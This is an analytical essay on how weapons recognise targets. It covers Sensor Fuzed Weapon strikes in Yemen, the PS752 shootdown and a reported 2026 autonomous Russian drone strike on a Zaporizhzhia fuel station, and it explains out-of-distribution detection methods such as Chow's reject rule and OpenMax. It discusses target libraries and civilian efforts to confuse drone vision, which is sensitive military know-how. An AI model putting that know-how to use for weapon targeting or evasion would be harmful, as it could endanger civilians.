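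A skeet that cannot tell military vehicles from civilian ones relies on the aircrew to drop it where nearly every vehicle is hostile. According to DOT&E's *Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)*, a 1998 report by the Pentagon's testing office, the weapon was designed for use against "armored and support vehicle combat formations". The assumption that every vehicle is hostile is close to true for enemy columns but false on a road that tankers and vegetable lorries also use, and the skeet's readings would not show the difference.

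An upgrade that began in 1996 aimed to make the weapon more effective against cooler and softer targets, according to the DOT&E report for fiscal year 2000. A profile that accepts cooler vehicles finds more enemy lorries, but it may also match more civilian ones, just as Patriot's broad missile criteria matched a descending Tornado. The upgraded sensor might offset this by measuring more, but that is unclear from the office's description. The warhead is a separate danger to nearby people and unarmoured vehicles, because a ring of sixteen smaller penetrators around the main one widens its effect.

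### Attacks in Yemen in 2015 and 2016

A coalition led by Saudi Arabia began bombing the Houthi movement in Yemen on 26 March 2015. Amnesty International's *Bombs fall from the sky day and night* (2015) classes the war as non-international because the coalition intervened with the Yemeni government's agreement. Additional Protocol I covers international wars, so its Article 52(2) did not bind the parties as a treaty rule, but customary law still required them to distinguish military objectives from civilian objects.

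Human Rights Watch (2016) counted at least six air strikes with CBU-105s. The table combines its findings with those of Amnesty researchers, who found the remains at Harf Sofian.

| Date and place | Nearest known military presence | People hurt | Remains of the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April 2015, al-Shaaf | Not recorded | None recorded | Video only |
| 27 April 2015, al-Amar | Army complex 2 to 3 km away | Two or three, probably including at least two civilians | Canisters, one with a skeet inside |
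| 21 May 2015, Sanhan | Guards at a compound linked to former president Saleh | Ten guards, according to one of them | At least 20 unexploded skeets, according to the same guard |
| 29 June 2015, Harf Sofian | Not recorded | None recorded | An empty canister |
| 12 December 2015, al-Hayma | Port partly occupied by Houthi forces | A woman and two children | A canister and bomb parts |
| 15 February 2016, Amran | Huts that Houthi forces occupied, according to factory staff | None | Canisters with skeets attached |

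Human Rights Watch (2015) visited al-Amar less than three weeks after the attack there. The attack happened at about 11 a.m. on the weekly market day, when hundreds of people from nearby villages were present. A resident, Ayid Muhammad Haydar, saw about 40 parachutes, which is consistent with roughly four bombs carrying 160 skeets in total. People fled, leaving their cars, produce and livestock behind. Hospital staff in Saada said they had received three wounded civilians, while Haydar had heard of two wounded people, one of them a fighter. The researchers could not find the wounded to interview.

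Near the canisters, the researchers found six small craters in the asphalt that were consistent with skeets. The craters could mean that skeets fired at vehicles on the road, though nobody documented a damaged vehicle there. A skeet that failed to destroy itself in the air could perhaps leave a similar mark. Haydar heard roughly 15 small explosions over two hours and roughly 20 more the next day, long after any working skeet should have fired or destroyed itself. Some of the earlier explosions may have come from other weapons, because aircraft were bombing the army complex that day.

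The injuries at al-Hayma are better documented. Human Rights Watch interviewed villagers who saw two groups of about 20 parachutes fall towards the port before the wind carried some to their village, 1.5 kilometres away. Metal fragments flew into one house and wounded Aziza Ahmad Ahdab and her four-year-old daughter, Salama. Doctors had to amputate Ahdab's lower right leg. In another house, a munition wounded 15-year-old Homadi Hassan Muliked in the abdomen. Muhammad Zeid Ahmad said that an object broke through his wall, seemed to move when he did, and exploded after about a minute. The organisation rejected the idea that the weapon had followed him, because skeets cannot detect people.

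The coast guard and Houthi forces each held part of the port, and fishermen and petrol smugglers still used it. A photograph taken after the attack shows fishing boats on fire. Even a sensor that identified every boat perfectly would not have established which ones served the Houthis. The same problem arises with the huts at Amran. The cement company used them until, according to its staff, Houthi forces moved in. Houthi use could make a hut a military objective without changing its outline.

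These reports show that CBU-105s hurt civilians, but not that a skeet ever mistook a civilian vehicle for a military one. All the identified civilian victims at al-Hayma were in their homes, which suggests drifting canisters or malfunctions at least as strongly as false detections. Human Rights Watch found no armoured vehicle, intact or destroyed, at any of the strike sites it documented. So either the skeets had few of their intended targets beneath them, or someone removed the wrecks before researchers arrived.

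The closest case to a recognition error is hearsay. Several people told Human Rights Watch researchers they had heard that cluster munitions hit a military truck with a family inside, on a road between Amran and Hajjah. A local news outlet reported a similar incident on 21 May 2015. If the story is true, the recogniser correctly identified a military vehicle, but the attack still hit civilians.

In early July 2015, Amnesty's researchers saw more than 20 burnt vehicles on the road between Saada governorate and Sanaa, including oil tankers and lorries that had carried apples, tomatoes, flour and goats. They saw no sign of military use. Air strikes had hit the vehicles, but the researchers did not identify the weapons, and pilots may have chosen each target, so the wrecks are not evidence against the CBU-105. They do indicate the kind of traffic one of its skeets could encounter on a road in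 northern Yemen.

### What the coalition and Textron replied

The coalition's spokesman, Brigadier General al-Assiri, told reporters on 29 March 2015, "We are not using cluster bombs at all," according to Human Rights Watch (2015). By early May, CNN had reported that a Saudi military spokesman acknowledged using CBU-105s against armoured vehicles. In January 2016 the spokesman told CNN that the coalition had used them once, in Hajjah in April 2015, "against vehicles" and not indiscriminately. The remains from the other sites contradict the claim of a single use. The phrase "against vehicles" also leaves open who was using the vehicles.

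Textron's spokesman, David Sylvestre, said in February 2016 that the weapons "are made to target armored-vehicles" and not people. The Pentagon and DARPA described the intended use more broadly, to include unarmoured vehicles. Sylvestre also said that the company was not in the plane dropping the bomb, and that a drop too close to civilians "is not supposed to happen". This argument has some merit, because the weapon works as intended only if the user ensures that the vehicles below are hostile. US policy also required buyers to use it only against clearly defined military targets, away from places where civilians normally live. But the policy gave the skeet no way to check whether the user had met these conditions.

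The policy also limited unexploded munitions to 1% across the intended operating environments, and American officials said that the CBU-105 met the limit. Amnesty International (2016) argued that the dud skeets in Yemen contradicted this. Jenzen-Jones points out that a skeet cannot arm until its canister releases it, so the skeets still attached to their canisters were probably less dangerous than ordinary unexploded bomblets. Counting duds at a few sites cannot give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many bombs the coalition dropped.

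Textron announced on 30 August 2016 that it would discontinue the Sensor-Fuzed Weapon. According to Aviation Week's *Textron Kills War-driven Sensor-Fuzed Weapon In Restructuring*, the company said that sales had relied on foreign customers. Other armed forces still hold the weapon.

### Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020 an air defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, which had just taken off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Iranian air defences were expecting retaliation, but the authorities had not closed the airspace to airliners.

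In their final report, published in March 2021, Iran's accident investigators found that the crew had not realigned the missile launcher with north after moving it, so the directions on its display were wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was on its normal route out of the airport, but the display showed it in the wrong part of the sky, and the operator took it for a threat. He tried to report it to his command centre, got no answer, and fired without the required approval.

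A Canadian government forensic team published an analysis in June 2021, without access to the crash site or the crew. It found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown and concluded that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target. It also blamed senior Iranian officials for leaving the airspace open during a high alert. Canada and Ukraine both considered the Iranian report inadequate, partly because it described the sequence of errors without explaining why the system allowed them.

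People decided to fire on PS752, and neither investigation attributed the decision to recognition software. The case is therefore evidence of how a crew reasons under a closed-world assumption, not of how any classifier performs. An airliner leaving Tehran was among the most ordinary objects in that sky, but the crew was looking for attackers, and the faulty bearing removed the clue that would have tied this aircraft to the airport. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* had misread a correct display, whereas the PS752 operator reasoned from a false one, and the failed call to the command centre removed the most obvious way to correct the error.

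### Captured armour behind tractors

Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, videos spread of Ukrainian tractors towing abandoned Russian armoured vehicles. Many are hard to verify, and some of the drivers may have been soldiers. The videos are still useful for testing the legal inference, because a good recogniser would identify the towed vehicle correctly.

Suppose a drone's software recognises a T-72 that a Ukrainian farmer is towing with his tractor. If the drone is Ukrainian, an attack would destroy a captured tank on its way to Ukrainian forces and probably kill the farmer. If the drone is Russian, there is a reasonable argument that the tank remains a military objective, since the Ukrainian army may repair it and send it back into battle. The attacker would still have to consider the farmer, who is a civilian. Lawyers could disagree about whether towing a tank to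 the army amounts to taking a direct part in the fighting. If he is only clearing a burnt-out hull from his field, destroying it offers hardly any military advantage.

The image may be identical in all of these situations, even though they differ in who captured the tank, where it is going and whether anyone can repair it. The tow is a visible sign that something is unusual, but it does not show which situation applies, because armies also tow their own damaged tanks to use them again.

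### Would more civilian training images help?

Training recognisers on many more civilian objects would help distinguish them from military objects only when the two look different.

Let p be the share of pickup trucks on some road that fighters are using. Let m be the probability that a pickup in military use produces a particular image, and c the probability that a civilian one does. The probability that the truck in the image is in military use is then:

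p × m ÷ (p × m + (1 − p) × c)

If the fighters drive ordinary pickups with nothing visible on them, m equals c, so the two cancel and the result is p. If fighters use 5 of every 100 pickups, the best possible recogniser gives every pickup a 5% probability of being used by fighters. This holds whether it trained on a thousand images or a million, because more images improve the estimates of m and c but cannot create a difference between them.

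A well-calibrated estimate of 5% would still be useful, because a weapon could be programmed to hold fire when the estimate is that low. But p changes from road to road and from day to day. It might be 60% near a front line and close to zero beside a market, and engineers cannot learn its future value from old images.

The skeets used in Yemen apply fixed criteria to heat and laser readings, so civilian images would not have helped them. A future version with a camera and a learned classifier might reject a tanker or a lorry full of goats, which would be an improvement if false detections of vehicles were happening. It would not have stopped canisters from drifting into al-Hayma or the coalition from bombing beside a market.

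For PS752, the equivalent of civilian images would be radar tracks of airliners. The radar's misalignment did not affect speed, height or rate of climb, so a classifier trained on departures might still have recognised a climbing airliner. One that relied on known departure routes could have done worse, because the false bearing placed the aircraft off all of them. A working link to someone with the flight schedule would have been a simpler remedy.

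A recogniser trained on images of towed tanks could detect a tow and refer the case to a person. It could not learn from those images which tows are lawful targets, because a person labelling them who sees only a tractor and a T-72 cannot tell where the tank is going any better than from the drone's own images.

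## The autonomous drone strike in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

A recogniser that works as intended can also lead to an attack on a civilian object if its target library contains such objects. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians beside a fuel station in Zaporizhzhia, a large city near the front in south-eastern Ukraine. The New York Times reported on 24 August that operators had sent the drone to the station, but that onboard software was to choose the exact point to hit, probably propane tanks. If that is right, the drone was an autonomous weapon, and somebody had included propane tanks in its target library.

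### The strike

The drone was a Molniya, a small fixed-wing aircraft built from plywood and simple parts that flies its warhead into the target. Militarnyi's *Lightning 13* puts the cost of one model at up to $1,600. In the standard version, a pilot wearing goggles steers by radio using video from a nose camera. Kohanets's *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss* reports that Russia later added machine-vision homing. On 3 July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, warned that Russian forces had begun using a fully autonomous version in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia. Levytska's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) published the warning three days before the strike.

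Ivan Fedorov, the head of the regional administration, gave the first official account. He said the drone had struck the grounds of a gas station, killing two people and injuring nine, including an eight-year-old boy, according to prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*. The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

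Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, a summary of the later New York Times investigation, instead reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Both accounts could be true if the building stood right beside the station, but the difference matters because a drone that hit a wall never reached the object it was supposed to choose.

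### The forensic evidence

Ukrainian air defence officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators examined wreckage from several Molniyas. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), from a Russian news site in exile, lists their reasons for thinking that the drones chose their own targets. The drones had cameras but no antennas for remote control. The one that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. The wreckage contained Jetson Orin modules, small computers that the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. The modules were not encrypted, so the investigators could see the terrain pictures stored for navigation and code that, they said, showed which kinds of object the drone would attack.

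The missing antennas and the radio silence almost rule out a pilot steering by radio. But a drone that follows stored pictures to a fixed point would also have no antennas and be silent on radio, and it would not need to recognise anything when it got there. The Jetson Orin could be used for either navigation or target recognition. Only the code bears directly on target selection, and the public has only the investigators' description of it.

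Outside sources have confirmed only the hardware. Reporters photographed the modules in two wrecked drones, and Nvidia identified them. But Meduza notes that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and reports differ on whether investigators read that drone's module or only modules from others. The role of the propane tanks is therefore inferred from the list of classes and from what stood at the station.

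Ukrainian officials have an interest in drawing attention to Western chips in Russian weapons. Russian authorities had not publicly acknowledged the strike when Gizmodo published *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* in August. The evidence makes it likely that Russia was using Molniyas that chose their own targets in Zaporizhzhia that summer. It is somewhat less certain that the drone in this strike chose its own target.

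News reports disagree about what was new about the strike. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) widens this to the first deaths that Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, and the Austrian newspaper Krone called it a world first. Bondar's narrower claim is the safest, because the skeets of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon also select their own targets, and bombs carrying them injured civilians in Yemen a decade earlier.

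### Three failures and the answer "unknown"

The target library contained a civilian object, the flight path ran into a building, and there is no sign that the presence of people nearby affected the attack. A recogniser that could label objects "unknown" would probably not have prevented any of these failures.

Beskrestnov said the day after the strike that the autonomous Molniyas usually run YOLOv5, according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). YOLOv5 is a freely available neural network that detects objects in an image and gives each a class and a confidence score. The software then drops detections below a set threshold, so it does not have to assign a class to everything in view, unlike the softmax classifier that had to label a combine harvester a tank. The remaining errors are lookalikes, such as a clinic's water tank that scores highly as a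 propane tank. An "unknown" output could catch some of these. But propane tanks at a fuel station are ordinary examples of a listed class, and a better recogniser would only find them more reliably.

The tanks were on the list because Russia was attacking fuel stations. The Center for Information Resilience, a nonprofit that investigates war crimes, recorded 66 attacks on Ukrainian fuel stations in June 2026, up from 15 in May, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone attacks make stopping for gas in Ukraine a deadly gamble* (2026). Russia also used other kinds of drone, including a 200-kilogram Geran that hit a station hundreds of kilometres from the fighting and injured six people. The designers may have chosen propane tanks because they explode and a camera can see them, whereas a station's petrol tanks are usually underground.

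Ukrainians disagree about whether the stations have military value. The defence expert Viktor Kevliuk thinks the campaign is aimed mainly at civilians, but he told the Kyiv Independent that Ukrainian troops rely heavily on commercial stations behind the front. The governor of Mykolaiv region, Vitalii Kim, said that the army does not refuel at the stations Russia is hitting (Euromaidan Press, 2026). Both may be right about different regions. Whoever is right about Zaporizhzhia, the software could not have taken military use into account, because a class called "propane tank" contains no information about who refuels there.

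Operators can also give a drone a class list without choosing a particular object. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Beskrestnov describes giving such a drone a picture of what a warehouse looks like and telling it to fly in a certain direction and attack the first one it sees, which might hold ammunition or grain. In Zaporizhzhia the operators had at least specified the station, so the software had only a few objects to choose from, and humans alone decided to attack a fuel station in a city.

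The collision with the building was a failure of flight planning. As an invented example, if a block of flats 27 metres high stood 60 metres in front of the tanks, a drone diving straight at them would have to descend at more than 24° to clear the roof. At 15° it would hit the wall 16 metres up. The geometry complicates the published account, because a building that blocked the drone's straight path to the tanks would also have blocked the camera's view of them. So either the drone had seen the tanks from higher up and then sank below that line, or it was still following its programmed course and had not yet chosen a target. In the second case, the recogniser had no candidate target to classify as "unknown". Stored building heights, or a rule to climb when the target disappears from view, would have been more useful than the ability to answer "unknown".

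Piloted Molniyas have also hit buildings. The first one Russia used in combat struck a high-rise in Kharkiv in November 2024, though Militarnyi does not report whether the pilot was aiming at it.

The published accounts describe a list of objects to attack but no object whose presence would stop an attack. This is only weak evidence that the drone had no such safeguard, since the code is not public. Recognising people would not have been the hard part, because "person" is one of the most common classes in computer vision. The drone seems to have lacked a rule to stop an attack when it detected people. Such a rule would rarely allow an attack on a working fuel station in daytime, so anyone who sends a drone to one has in effect decided against the rule. A check for people around the tanks might also have missed those who died, who were sheltering below a wall that the drone was not aiming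 at.

A Molniya that classified an object as "unknown" would still have to come down somewhere, like the Lancet that lost its target, and none of the accounts mentions a safe place for it to land.

### Related Russian drones

Investigators have found the same Nvidia module in at least four families of Russian weapons, though the evidence that it recognises targets varies from one family to another. The table draws on Tom's Hardware, Gwara Media and International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

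| Weapon | Type | What the recognition claim rests on | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molniya, autonomous version | Cheap fixed-wing attack drone | Code listing object classes, as Ukrainian investigators describe it | Zaporizhzhia, in tests since May 2026 |
| V2U | Loitering weapon | Ukrainian intelligence took one apart in 2025 | In combat since February 2025; fuel stations in Kharkiv in May 2026 |
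| MS001 | Upgraded Shahed, a long-range attack drone | Statement by a Ukrainian general | One intercepted in Sumy region |
| S-71M Monochrome | Cruise missile | Only the presence of the module | Ukraine reported it in August 2026 |

The V2U compares its camera picture with stored terrain photographs, probably because Ukrainian jamming makes satellite navigation unreliable. Beskrestnov thinks the autonomous Molniya is very similar, and that Russia spent several years training the V2U's network before moving it to a cheaper aircraft. The MS001 is harder to judge. A Ukrainian general said in 2025 that it could recognise objects, but in July and September 2026 Beskrestnov still described AI on Shaheds as "a matter of time". Perhaps the MS001 was a rare prototype, or its module mostly handles navigation.

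Moving the technology to the Molniya matters because so many of these drones are in use. Beskrestnov told Radio NV that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 of them a month. Most are still piloted, but the computer needed to convert one costs only a few hundred dollars.

Ukrainian interceptors first shot down an autonomous Molniya in early July, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). The aircraft had a circuit designed to blow it up when someone opened the top cover. The makers evidently wanted to keep the contents secret, so it is odd that they left the module unencrypted.

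### Ukraine's own tests

Mykhailo Fedorov, who was Ukraine's defence minister until shortly before the New York Times article, told the newspaper that Ukraine had also recently tested a fully autonomous system, against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. Although Ukraine also targeted fuel, attacking a military depot is very different from attacking a city filling station.

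An earlier test reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed sending ten autonomous quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut two years before, with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. That instruction hardly needs a target library because it assumes, as the skeet's criteria do, that everything in the area is hostile. Medics, prisoners and remaining residents were therefore protected only if they were elsewhere. The account comes from the manufacturer and describes a single test.

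Beskrestnov says that Ukraine began using AI to search for targets before Russia did, but mostly to find hidden equipment in reconnaissance pictures. Ukraine has prototypes of autonomous attack drones, but Russia moved faster to large numbers. With Ukraine's interceptors for Shaheds, an operator still picks the incoming drone and orders the attack, and the software then recognises and follows that one target.

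### Sheeting around the tanks

Zaporizhzhia has about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, and people there now also prop plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the recognition software. Tyres are placed on bombers for the same reason, but here civilians are trying to hide civilian objects.

Nobody has published a test of the sheeting. It could work by pushing the network's confidence score for the tank below the threshold, but a drone that finds no tank might attack another listed object at the station or fly on to a preset point. Russia could also photograph sheeted tanks and retrain the network. Some station owners have removed their liquefied gas tanks or encased them in concrete, measures that do not depend on the software.

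### Whether self-guiding weapons are more accurate

Developers argue that self-targeting drones can identify objects more precisely than a remote pilot can under battlefield conditions. Their case is good where the alternative is a weapon that cannot recognise its target. A long-range drone that loses satellite navigation can come down almost anywhere, whereas one that recognises a fuel depot can correct its course. Beskrestnov expects jamming to make satellite navigation impossible across both countries, so Ukraine's own long-range strikes will need similar target recognition. Accurate attacks on military depots would spare nearby houses.

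In the Molniya, the software replaces a pilot who steers using a camera. The Austrian colonel Markus Reisner points out in *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, from the Slovenian news site 24ur, that a pilot can hesitate or turn away at the last moment. That ability protects nobody if the pilot is determined to hit a fuel station, and a pilot whose radio link fails near the ground can no longer turn the drone away. No one has published hit rates for piloted and autonomous Molniyas, so how they compare is unknown.

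A lower error rate would not guarantee fewer accidents, because an army might launch more drones. Suppose jamming sends 40 of every 100 piloted drones astray, while 15 of every 100 autonomous drones go astray for other reasons. If immunity to jamming leads an army to launch 300 autonomous drones instead of 100 piloted ones, there will be 45 stray crashes instead of 40. These numbers are invented, though the rise in US strikes after Maven reached Somalia shows that growth on that scale is possible.

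Accuracy also means hitting the object that the sender or the software chose. If this drone had cleared the building, it would probably have hit propane tanks surrounded by cars and people, and the explosion could easily have killed more than three people.

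## How a classifier can be made to answer "unknown"

SAIP could answer "unknown" because it compared each chip with stored templates and rejected poor matches. A neural network that ends in a softmax has no "unknown" answer unless engineers add one. Most methods compute a score that should be high for listed types and low for everything else, and the classifier answers "unknown" when the score falls below a threshold. This is novelty detection, which machine-learning papers also call out-of-distribution detection. Open-set recognition also names the type of each target it accepts as listed.

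### Chow's reject rule

In 1970 C. K. Chow published the best rule for abstention, which is a system's refusal to decide, with the case dropped or passed to a person. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0 and an abstention c. If the most probable type has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average. The classifier should therefore abstain whenever

p ≤ 1 − c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and c = 0.2. The classifier names a class if that class's probability exceeds 0.8 and otherwise abstains. It gives the same answer at 0.88 as at 0.96, so a method can follow the rule without estimating every probability exactly.

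For a weapon, c measures how bad it is to hold fire relative to hitting the wrong object. If hitting the wrong object is 50 times as bad, c is 0.02 and the weapon needs a probability above 98% to fire. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets c vary from one input to the next. A ship's gun could then use a higher c, and so a lower threshold, for something closing on the ship than for something flying past. Abstaining takes only a little of an analyst's time with SAIP, but a missile that abstains may lose its target.

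Chow's rule is optimal only if the probability p is correct. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that exact class probabilities are never available in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that errors in the estimates make the rule suboptimal, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. With a threshold of 0.8, the rule would have accepted the answers of the Air Force missile detector, which reported 90% confidence but was mostly wrong.

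*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) restates Chow's rule as a threshold on a density ratio, which compares how likely an input is under two probability distributions. The paper proves that for any abstention cost, some threshold on this ratio gives the same decisions as the original rule. But the best decision still depends on how far the classifier's probabilities are from the true ones, which nobody knows once the system is in the field.

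Chow's rule works well for a blurred vehicle that could be a tank or a personnel carrier, but it can fail on unlisted objects, because the classifier may be confident about them. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of open-world recognition, summarises the distinction as "uncertain is not unknown". With c = 0.3, for example, Chow's rule would accept the combine harvester that softmax classified as a tank with 73% confidence.

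### Open space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, explained why classifiers give names to objects unlike anything in their training data. Each image can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its measured features. A linear support vector machine, a common type of classifier, separates two classes with a plane and gives everything on one side the same name, however far it is from any training example. They called the region far from known examples open space, and defined a classifier's open space risk as

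open space risk = volume of open space labelled as the target ÷ total volume labelled as the target

As an invented example, suppose a classifier uses only length. Its training tanks are 6 to 8 metres long, and it calls anything longer than 6 metres a tank, including a 16-metre lorry. On a scale that ends at 30 metres, the "tank" label covers 24 metres, 22 of which contain no training tank, so the open space risk is 92%. An upper limit of 9 metres shortens the labelled stretch to 3 metres, 1 of which is open space, and the risk falls to 33%. The 1-vs-set machine, built by Scheirer and colleagues, similarly adds a second plane to limit how far the target label extends.

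A limit of exactly 8 metres would bring the risk to zero, but it would also reject a tank with fuel drums on its rear. The method therefore minimises a sum:

open space risk + λ × error on the training data

The number λ sets how much weight the known examples get relative to the risk from unknown ones. Its best value depends on the inputs the classifier will receive later, so the training data doesn't determine it.

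The paper also measures how open a recognition problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × types in training ÷ (types in the test + types to recognise))

If a recogniser has to recognise the ten types it trained on, and the test adds two unlisted types, openness is about 5%. If the test contains 100 types in all, openness is 57%. The SAIP test had only two unlisted types, while a country road in wartime would have many more. A recogniser that rejects confusers well in a small test has therefore faced a much easier problem than it would on a battlefield.

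Bendale and Boult (2015) pointed out in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that this definition does not specify how to measure distance, or in which space. Two images of the same tank can differ in almost every pixel, so comparing images pixel by pixel is a poor choice. Later methods mostly measure the distance between the numbers the network computes internally from each image.

### The maximum-softmax baseline and AUROC

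The simplest method for neural networks uses a number they already produce. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) takes the highest softmax probability as the score and treats low-scoring inputs as unknown. This is the same minimum-confidence test that the harvester could pass. The paper added a careful measurement of how well it works.

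A classifier's confidence can be misleading as a probability and still be useful for ranking inputs. In one experiment, a network trained to read handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, which, taken literally, would mean the noise was almost certainly a digit. But real digits usually scored even higher, so a high enough threshold could still separate most of the digits from most of the noise.

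They measured this separation with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of known inputs that a threshold accepts against the share of unknown inputs it accepts, for every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen known input scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. If three known vehicles score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80 and two unknown ones score 0.90 and 0.60, the known vehicle scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

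The digit network scored 90% against noise and 85% against printed characters. A network that classified photographs of ten kinds of object scored 95% against photographs of scenes. The worst result came from a program that labelled parts of speech, which had trained on newspaper text and scored 61% against weblogs. Its average confidence on the weblogs was 93%. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the weblogs were unusually close to the training text. An unlisted tank is probably a similar case for a military recogniser, since it differs from listed tanks far less than noise differs from a digit.

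*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credited this paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and found that its baseline was still not trivial to beat five years later.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult's OpenMax replaces the softmax step with one that has an extra output for "unknown". It works on the raw scores that a network produces just before softmax. An image of a shark usually gets a high score for the shark's species and moderate scores for other sharks and whales, so the whole pattern of scores carries more information than the highest score alone.

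After training, engineers average the raw scores of the correctly classified images of each type to get a typical pattern for that type. They measure how far each of those images lies from the pattern, and fit the largest distances with a Weibull distribution, a curve that statisticians use for extreme values. For a new image, the curve converts the distance from a type's pattern into a probability that the image is an outlier for that type. OpenMax uses this probability to reduce the type's score, and adds the amount it removed to the score for "unknown".

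Suppose the earlier scores of 2.0 for tank, 0.5 for personnel carrier and 0.1 for howitzer have outlier probabilities of 90%, 80% and 80%. If we leave out a smaller correction for rank, OpenMax lowers the scores to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.02 and gives "unknown" the 2.28 it removed. Softmax over these four scores gives "unknown" 75% and "tank" 9%. With outlier probabilities of 5% for "tank" and 90% for the other two, "tank" would get 63% and "unknown" 18%. So OpenMax also lowers the confidence for a genuine tank somewhat, and Bendale and Boult acknowledge that it rejects more inputs than softmax at the same threshold.

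The formula works less well when all the raw scores are negative, like the −3.0, −4.5 and −4.9 of the earlier example. Taking 90% off each score raises it, and "unknown" gets a total of about −11, which gives it a probability of almost zero. OpenMax has a second test that rejects any image whose highest probability is too low. The tank would win with 37%, so a threshold of 50% would still reject the image.

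Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images. Of these, 50,000 belonged to the 1,000 categories the network was trained on and 15,000 to other categories. The remaining 15,000 were "fooling" images, which researchers had generated to make a network answer confidently, although people see nothing meaningful in them. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points, and 9,847 more than softmax without a threshold. It was particularly good at rejecting fooling images.

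OpenMax did less well on near relatives of the known categories. Bendale and Boult write that it will probably not reject unknown classes that are only fine-grained variants of known ones. They also prove that OpenMax limits open space risk, but the proof concerns distances between patterns of raw scores. If the network gives a harvester a pattern close to a typical tank's, the harvester is not in open space by this measure, and the proof does not guarantee that OpenMax will reject it.

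OpenMax also needs a sample of unknown images, which engineers use to choose its settings. One setting is how many of the largest distances to fit the Weibull curve to. Fitting more of them made OpenMax reject more images, both unknown and known, and Bendale and Boult settled on 20. The sample only sets the general sensitivity, since nobody can tune a system against every possible unknown object.

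### Energy and distance scores

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) also starts from the raw scores, but combines them into a single number:

energy = −log(e^(score 1) + e^(score 2) + … )

Unlike softmax confidence, negative energy depends on the overall size of the scores. The two earlier sets of scores both gave the tank 73%, but their negative energies are 2.3 (for 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1) and −2.7 (for −3.0, −4.5 and −4.9), so a threshold at zero would accept the first image and reject the second. In an example from the paper, a known and an unknown image had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

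Engineers can compute the energy of any trained network's output without retraining the network, so the method is easy to add to an existing recogniser. It still won't label a harvester "unknown" if the harvester's raw scores are as high as a real tank's.

Distance scores use the features that a network computes before its final layer. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reviews several of these scores. An early one, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an image's features are from a class's average, relative to how much the class normally varies. Suppose the standard deviation for tanks is 4 in one feature and 0.5 in another. A difference of 2 from the average is unremarkable in the first feature, at half a standard deviation, but very unusual in the second, at four standard deviations.

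This method assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud in the feature space. A later method drops that assumption and uses the distance to the k-th nearest training image. With k = 5, an image counts as familiar if at least five training images lie within the threshold distance. Front and side views of vehicles can then form separate clouds, and the empty space between them does not count as familiar.

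Both depend on the network's features to separate unlisted objects from listed ones. A network trained only to tell three military vehicles apart learns features that distinguish those three, but its training does not specifically require it to keep features that distinguish all of them from farm machinery.

### Training with sample outliers

Another approach is to show the network some outliers during training and penalise it for being confident about them. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used noise as outliers. Half of the noise images were training images with their pixels shuffled, and half had random pixel values. They blurred both kinds to make them somewhat more like pictures. The training then minimises

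error on known images + λ × log of the highest probability given to a noise image

With three listed types, the second term is smallest when the network gives each type a probability of one third. A minimum confidence threshold can then easily reject the image. Hein and colleagues found that networks trained this way were still confident about images that differed only slightly from the training noise. In a stricter version, the training procedure searches around each noise image for the variant that makes the network most confident, and penalises the network's confidence on that variant. This substantially reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated image collections, while errors on the original task stayed about the same.

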